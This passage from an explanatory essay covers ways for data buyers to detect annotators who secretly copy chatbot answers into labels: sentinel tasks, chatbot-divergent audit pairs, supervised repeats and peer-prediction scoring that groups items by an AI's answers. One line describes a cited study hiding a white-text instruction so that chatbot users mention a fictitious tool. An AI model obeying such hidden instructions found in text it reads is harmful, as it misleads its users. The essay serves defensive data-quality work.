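Simple attention checks have the same weakness. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a project that spent almost £800 on human annotation and offered a bonus for passing a check that was meant to be easy. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed, but the AI models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both did. A buyer who rejected everyone who failed would have lost about three-quarters of the workers and kept any who had consulted either model.

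### Paying people to catch an AI's mistakes

Paying for accuracy has a similar problem when annotators use AI openly. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study a buyer who gives annotators an AI's suggested answer and pays them to correct it. Annotators can accept the suggestion without checking it, and the better the AI is, the less they lose by doing so. If checking costs $1.80 in effort and catches every error, an annotator paid only for correct answers needs at least $18 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. That minimum rises to $36 at a 5% error rate and $180 at 1%.

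Yin and colleagues prove that any rule that rewards only measured accuracy, such as spot audits or golden questions, requires pay that grows without limit as the AI improves. The proof assumes that the same rule must work however accurate the AI is. A buyer who knew the AI's error rate could hold pay down by judging annotators on more items as the AI got better, but at an error rate of 1%, even 1,000 items with known answers would contain only about ten mistakes.

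Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. They argue that a sensible manager might delay using a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. They also think oversight costs less when an AI is predictably weak at some tasks, because people then know where to look.

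Yin and colleagues propose that the buyer deliberately show a wrong suggestion on a small, random share of items, which they call sentinel tasks, and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If 5% of items are sentinels, a bonus of $36 for each correction makes checking worthwhile. This costs the buyer an average of $1.80 a label, however accurate the AI is.

Annotators must not be able to recognise the sentinels. The buyer can make sentinels by altering an AI's output, which is easy on a large scale but may produce unnatural errors. The buyer can also reuse mistakes that the AI really made and other people corrected. These look like any other suggestion, but the buyer needs a stock of them. In simulations that combined the method with choosing which items to send to people, the budget needed for a given precision fell by about 80% on opinion-survey data and 70% on protein data. The simulated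 annotators behaved as the theory assumes, so real savings may be smaller.

### Questions on which people and chatbots differ

A buyer can't plant errors in a chatbot that annotators use in secret. Yin and colleagues suggest that the buyer could instead add items the AI is known to get wrong, although this changes the mix of items in the dataset. For preference labels, the equivalent is a pair on which careful people and chatbots reliably choose different answers.

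A buyer could audit annotators with ten pairs on which 85% of careful annotators choose answer B and popular chatbots choose it only 20% of the time. If passing requires at least six choices of B, careful annotators pass 99% of the time and those who copy a chatbot pass 0.6% of the time. Annotators who answer at random pass 38% of the time, so the buyer still needs ordinary golden questions to catch them.

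Finding such pairs requires human labels that the buyer already trusts, probably from people who worked under supervision. The pairs also go out of date as chatbots change, and a pair that catches the use of one chatbot may not catch the use of another. Most seriously, some honest people prefer the same answers as the chatbots. If the buyer dismisses everyone who fails, the remaining annotators will disagree with AI more than the public does, and the dataset will be biased in the opposite direction.

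Repeated items offer a cheaper test. The AI judges that Awuni and colleagues studied often changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped, so a buyer who already repeats items to check self-consistency could swap the answers the second time. An annotator who copied such a judge would contradict themselves on about half of the repeats, far more often than most careful people would. The test would catch fewer people if newer chatbots are more consistent, and annotators could defeat it by asking the chatbot about each pair in both orders, though this would take more work.

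### Work logs, interviews and supervised repeats

Audits can also cover how annotators work. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes typical precautions from a study in which people labeled posts about well-being. The researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. They included three attention checks in each batch of 30 posts and excluded participants who failed two. They accept that no procedure can fully rule out AI use.

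In preference labeling, copied text is a useful clue that an annotator is asking a chatbot to choose, because the annotator has to give the chatbot two long answers. But photographing the answers with a phone leaves no trace in the log, and an honest annotator may copy a sentence to look up a fact.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used Prolific's check for suspicious behaviour, blocked pasting, and hid an instruction in small white text to mention a made-up AI tool called "Nexis". A buyer of preference labels could similarly hide an instruction to choose the worse answer in an easy pair, though annotators might notice it when they pasted the text elsewhere.

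An interview tests whether the annotator has thought about the item. A reviewer picks a recent label and asks why the annotator chose that answer and what would have changed their mind. Someone who never read the answers will struggle. If an interview costs the buyer $20 in staff time and annotator pay, holding one for 1% of labels adds an average of $0.20 to the cost of each label. But a good explanation is weak evidence of honest work, because most of Wu's participants explained choices they hadn't made. Annotators who are shy or speak the reviewer's language less well may also sound dishonest even when they did the work.

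Supervised repeats are more promising for questions of taste. The annotator relabels some earlier items without AI, in an office or a monitored session, and the buyer compares the two sets of labels. Suppose careful annotators repeat 95% of their choices, and a chatbot agrees with the annotator's own judgment on 70% of items. If passing requires at least 43 matches out of 50, careful annotators would pass 99.7% of the time, and someone who copied all their original labels from the chatbot would pass 0.7% of the time.

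This method needs no right answers and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. But someone who used the chatbot on a fifth of the items would pass 88% of the time, so the method mainly catches heavy users. They may account for most of the problem, as they did in Guntuku's data. The buyer also has to avoid very close pairs, because if careful people repeated only 80% of their choices, just 19% of them would pass.

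### What audits cost honest annotators

Logs collect information about everyone, including the honest majority. Xu and Malkin recorded participants' clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses, as well as their typing and pasting. Their consent form disclosed this, and a university ethics board approved the study. But a contractor who depends on the income is less free to refuse. The random screenshots that a former Outlier worker described could also capture private messages or medical details on a home computer.

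Buyers rarely know how often such evidence leads them to accuse the wrong person. Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used AI. To get known cases for training a detector, they ran a pilot with 88 student volunteers, telling some to use a chatbot and others not to. But the students behaved differently from people online. For example, they didn't browse other websites during the survey, and some pasted long chatbot answers without shortening them. A detector trained on such data might miss experienced cheats and flag honest people who switch tabs often.

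These errors matter less when the buyer only discards doubtful labels than when it dismisses annotators. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants, including those they suspected of using AI. A buyer who did the same could discard suspect work and still pay everyone who had worked honestly. However, annotators would lose no pay by using AI.

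## Scoring annotators by comparing their answers

Peer prediction needs only labels from other annotators, while most spot audits need known answers, expert time or supervised sessions. The buyer gives several people the same questions and scores each person by how informative their answers are about the others' answers, without deciding which are right. The buyer can then base pay on the scores or use them to choose whom to audit.

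### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed treating each rating as a forecast of someone else's rating. If the next person agrees 70% of the time when someone calls a reply harmful, a "harmful" rating counts as a 70% forecast that the next rating will be "harmful". The rater's pay depends on how accurate the forecast is. If everyone else is honest, a rater earns the most on average by being honest too. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. However, the buyer has to know in advance how well one person's rating predicts another's.

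Paying annotators whenever they agree requires no such knowledge, but it rewards laziness when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic and careful annotators judge 85% of messages correctly. Two careful annotators will agree on about 75% of messages, while someone who answers "not toxic" every time without reading will agree with a careful annotator on about 82%.

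*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a scoring rule to motivate effort when the buyer can see neither the effort nor the right answer. Two annotators who answer the same question each earn a point if they agree. The buyer then compares one annotator's answer to a second question with the other's answer to a third, and deducts a point if those match. Annotators don't know which questions the buyer will use for which purpose. Someone who always answers "not toxic" matches a careful annotator equally often on the same question and on different ones, so scores zero on average. Two careful annotators agree on about 75% of shared questions, but their answers to different questions match only 70% of the time, so they score about 0.05 on average.

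This rule suits questions with two possible answers, but many preference labels use a longer scale. Annotators could then match more often by reporting "much better" even when they thought an answer was only slightly better. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) therefore counts two ratings as agreeing if that pair turns up more often on the same question than on different ones. The paper also used 325,523 peer grades from online courses to check how often exact matching invites such misreporting. Exact matching was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

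Shnayder and colleagues proved that under their correlated agreement rule, no combination of strategies pays more than honest answers from everyone. Anyone who ignores the questions scores zero on average. The proof assumes that annotators' only source of information about a question is their own careful judgment, but a chatbot gives them a second source.

### Why copied answers score well

Suppose a popular chatbot picks the first answer in half of all comparisons and the second in the other half. Careful annotators match its choice 70% of the time, whichever answer it picks, and two careful annotators agree on 64% of questions. When one person's answer to a question is compared with another person's answer to a different question, the two match half the time. Subtracting this rate from the agreement on the same question gives two careful annotators a score of 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14.

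Someone who copies the chatbot agrees with careful annotators on 70% of questions and scores 0.20, so copying pays better even if nobody else does it. Two people who copy the same chatbot always agree and score 0.50. As with majority voting, their matching answers look like independent confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in real data, where GPT-4's preference labels were more informative about one expert's labels than a second expert's labels were.

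### Grouping questions by the AI's answer

Zhang and colleagues address this by giving annotators credit only for agreement that an AI's answers can't explain. The buyer first has a chatbot label the same comparisons, then puts those in which it chose the first answer into one group and those in which it chose the second into another.

The buyer then applies the earlier rule within each group. An annotator gains a point for agreeing with a peer on a question. The buyer picks another question the peer answered in the same group, and deducts a point if the peer's answer to it matches the annotator's answer to the original question. The final score averages many of these comparisons and weights each group by its share of the questions.

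In the group where the chatbot chose the first answer, careful annotators choose it 70% of the time. Two careful annotators answering different questions in this group agree by chance 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). They agree on 64% of shared questions, so they score 0.64 − 0.58 = 0.06. A copier always chooses the first answer here, so it agrees with careful annotators 70% of the time whether they answer the same question or different ones, and its score is zero. The other group works the same way.

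| Pair of annotators | Agreement on the same question | Score without grouping | Chance agreement within a group | Score with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful | 64% | 0.14 | 58% | 0.06 |
| One careful, one copier | 70% | 0.20 | 70% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |

Grouping also removes more than half of the careful annotators' score, because much of their agreement was on choices the chatbot would have made too. The buyer needs at least 600 comparisons with careful peers' labels to distinguish the remaining average of 0.06 from zero with a 5% risk of error either way, so a score based on a few dozen questions would mostly reflect chance.

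### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove two results under different assumptions. The first covers what they call naive strategies, in which annotators copy or guess on some share of their questions, chosen regardless of what they think of each one. Catching these strategies requires that, after the buyer groups the questions, two careful annotators have more in common than a copier has with a careful annotator or another copier.

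The second result covers any strategy, including one that mixes an annotator's own judgment with a chatbot's. It requires that the buyer's AI labels account for nearly everything that links a copier's labels to the right answers and to other copiers' labels.

Both results assume that the questions are interchangeable and that human judgment is the standard. If AI became much better than people at a task, the agreement left within the groups might be mostly shared human mistakes, which the method would then reward.

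Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other had 10,461 comparisons of AI answers on a five-point scale, each labelled by two ordinary annotators and two experts from Prolific. The researchers generated AI labels with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral.

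The stronger assumption failed. Even when the buyer and the copiers used the same model, their labels stayed linked after grouping. The weaker assumption held when the models matched, except on the preference data, where two sets of GPT-4 labels still had slightly more in common than two people's labels did (0.26 against 0.23 on the researchers' measure). If most annotators copied GPT-4, copying could therefore still pay better than careful work on preference labels, the kind that matters most here.

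### How well it caught simulated cheats

Nobody knew which of the original annotators had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied an AI on every question, some drew labels at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0 and 20% of the annotators. The researchers then measured how often an honest annotator scored higher than a cheater, where 50% is no better than chance.

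The table gives average results on the preference data. The third column gives the results for an older statistical method that estimates the right answers and each annotator's error rates together.

| Model that the AI users copied | Correlated agreement without grouping | Estimated error rates | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70% | 68% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 96% | 91% |
| Mistral | 89% | 94% | 93% |
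| Gemma | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Phi | 82% | 97% | 93% |

Grouping helped most against GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. The weaker models' labels differed enough from people's that the older method could detect them as outliers. Annotators have good reason to use the best chatbot they can get, so the GPT-4 row is probably the most relevant. In the worst tenth of the GPT-4 trials, the two other methods in the table did worse than chance, at 43% or less, while grouping reached up to 77%. On the social media comments, grouping was the best method or within two percentage points of the best for every model.

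The buyer and the copiers used the same prompt as well as the same model, which made the tests easier than real use. However, any real cheats among the original annotators counted as honest, which may have made the tests harder. The five models are also far behind today's chatbots, whose labels may be closer to people's and leave less human agreement to reward.

Even at 85%, a cheat outscores an honest annotator in about one of every seven pairs. That error rate is too high to justify dismissing people on the score alone, but the score could help a buyer decide whom to audit.

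### Copying only the close calls

Annotators who use a chatbot on only some questions may well pick the difficult ones, and the result for naive strategies doesn't cover this. In the invented example, suppose that for every 16 questions on which the chatbot chose the first answer, 12 are fairly close calls on which 70% of careful annotators also choose it. On three others 90% choose it, and on the last one only 10% do. The averages are the same as before, with 70% of careful annotators choosing the first answer and any two of them agreeing 64% of the time.

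An annotator who judges the four clear questions carefully and copies the chatbot on the 12 close calls agrees with careful peers on 73% of questions. Chance agreement is 67%, so the score is 0.06, the same as for someone who judges all 16 carefully. The close calls add nothing to anyone's score because people's answers to them are no more alike than answers across the whole group. The buyer gets no human judgment from this annotator on three-quarters of the questions and can't tell from the scores.

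Zhang and colleagues show that annotators who mix their own judgment with a chatbot's can even score higher than honest ones. In their example, annotators answer "yes" if either they or the chatbot would say yes. If all annotators do this, and the chatbots' answers stay linked after grouping, they can agree with each other more than honest annotators do. The researchers regard such strategies as impractical, which is fair for that example, but asking a chatbot only when unsure is ordinary.

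They conclude that catching every form of copying may require substantial checks against known answers. Golden questions would do little to catch an annotator who copies only on close calls, because good golden questions have clear answers. The buyer would need many trusted human labels on close calls, perhaps from supervised repeats.

### When the annotator's chatbot is different

Grouping by one model's answers does not fully remove another model's influence. In Zhang and colleagues' data, when copiers used a different model from the buyer's, their labels were often still much more closely linked to human labels than random guesses would be.

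A copier with a better chatbot can even outscore careful annotators. In the group of 16 questions, suppose the annotator's chatbot makes the same choices as the buyer's, except that it correctly picks the second answer on the one question where 90% of people prefer it. The copier then agrees with careful peers on 75% of questions, against 67.5% by chance, and scores 0.075, while the careful annotators still score 0.06.

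The buyer can label the questions with several models, score each annotator once per model and keep each person's lowest score. A copier should score badly when the questions are grouped by the labels of the model they used. This worked well in a test where the cheats chose between two models and the buyer had labels from both. The buyer still has to include the right models and keep them up to date, and each extra model gives honest annotators another chance of an unlucky low score. The problem is smaller if every copier uses a different chatbot, because their labels have less in common and older methods can pick them out.

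### Honest annotators with unusual views

Peer prediction can also make an honest minority view look like bad work. An annotator scores zero, like a copier, if their tastes are unrelated to other people's. Someone with opposite tastes, who chooses the first answer on a question as often as others choose the second, scores −0.06 in the example. An honest annotator who always happens to prefer the chatbot's choice also scores zero.

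Occasional disagreement does little harm to an annotator's score, which is averaged over many questions. Shnayder and colleagues also show that, on questions with two possible answers, some pairs of annotators can agree more closely than others, as long as every pair agrees more often than chance. The scoring is a problem for annotators who consistently see things differently, and they may be the people whose views a developer most needs to hear.

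*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) offers one solution, which is to ask respondents both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Answers score highest when they are more common than people predicted. If people expect 10% to prefer the blunter of two replies and 20% do, those who chose it score well despite being a minority. Honest answers score highest on average, even for people who believe few others agree with them. But annotators have to make a prediction for every question, and Shnayder and colleagues point out that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. Annotators could also get the prediction from a chatbot as easily as the label.

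In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to test and train AI models rather than annotators. They say the biggest barrier to using it in practice is the assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs. They prove that honesty can remain close to the best strategy without that assumption if the pools of participants and scoring models are large and varied enough. Annotation projects that collect about three labels per question fall far short of this condition.

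### Whether peer prediction makes spot audits worse

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argued that when a buyer already audits some labels, using peer prediction on the rest could increase the number of audits needed. They had in mind students grading one another's essays. A student can notice an essay's length or formatting at a glance, and if everyone grades on that, everyone agrees. A scoring rule based only on the grades can't distinguish this agreement from the kind that comes from careful reading, which takes more effort.

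Suppose careful judgment costs an annotator $1.80 more per label than copying, but earns an average of $20 more when the label is audited. If the buyer pays a flat rate for unaudited labels, careful judgment pays once the buyer audits 9% of labels. Suppose instead that the buyer pays $1 for each unaudited label that matches a peer's, and everyone copies the same chatbot. An annotator who switches to careful judgment matches the others only 70% of the time, so they lose an average of $0.30 on each unaudited label. Audits have to make up for that loss too, so the buyer must audit more than 10% of labels. Deducting $1 for matches across different questions doesn't help, because it costs the copiers and the careful annotator the same amount.

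Gao and colleagues proved that adding peer prediction to spot audits does not reduce the number of audits a buyer needs to make honest work the best outcome for everyone. Their proof covers every general-purpose peer-prediction rule they knew of.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues held the reward for an audited answer fixed, but a buyer who doubled the $20 could halve the number of audits. They also added up pay question by question, although paying annotators by rank can motivate more effort for the same money. Finally, they assumed that everyone who makes no effort gives the same answers.

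Without that last assumption, peer prediction looks much better. Xu and colleagues simulated 50 annotators with 50 questions each and asked what share of answers a buyer would have to check against the truth to motivate the same effort. At a moderate level of effort, paying for simple agreement motivated as much effort as checking more than 60% of answers, and paying for correlated agreement motivated as much as checking slightly less than 50%. Both were equivalent to checking a far smaller share when all annotators made little effort, because each annotator's score then depended on peers' unreliable answers.

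But the simulated annotators who made no effort guessed independently, so they had no shared shortcut. Xu and colleagues accept that the objection may still be very strong when annotators do share one, such as judging an AI's answers by how authoritative they sound. Assuming that everyone who makes no effort gives identical answers may be extreme for students skimming essays, but it is close to accurate for annotators who paste the same question into the same chatbot.

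Shnayder and colleagues had already pointed out that annotators gain nothing from shortcuts if careful judgment produces more agreement beyond chance than any shortcut could. This condition easily fails when annotators copy a chatbot, since two copiers score 0.50.

Zhang and colleagues' method avoids the objection in a different way, because the buyer has a copy of the shortcut. When everyone copies the buyer's model, grouping reduces their scores to zero, and anyone who switches to careful judgment loses nothing. At $1 a point, the buyer again has to audit 9% of labels. Once everyone is careful, an annotator who switched to copying would also lose an average of $0.06 per unaudited label, so auditing 8.7% of labels is enough to keep them careful. Larger payments would reduce audits further, but the buyer would have to pay $30 a point to eliminate audits, and annotators could then gain or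 lose $30 on a single label through luck.

The method corrects only for shortcuts that the buyer can reproduce. Annotators who all choose the longer answer would still agree for the wrong reason. The buyer could also group questions by which answer is longer, but each further division leaves fewer questions in each group and makes the scores less reliable.
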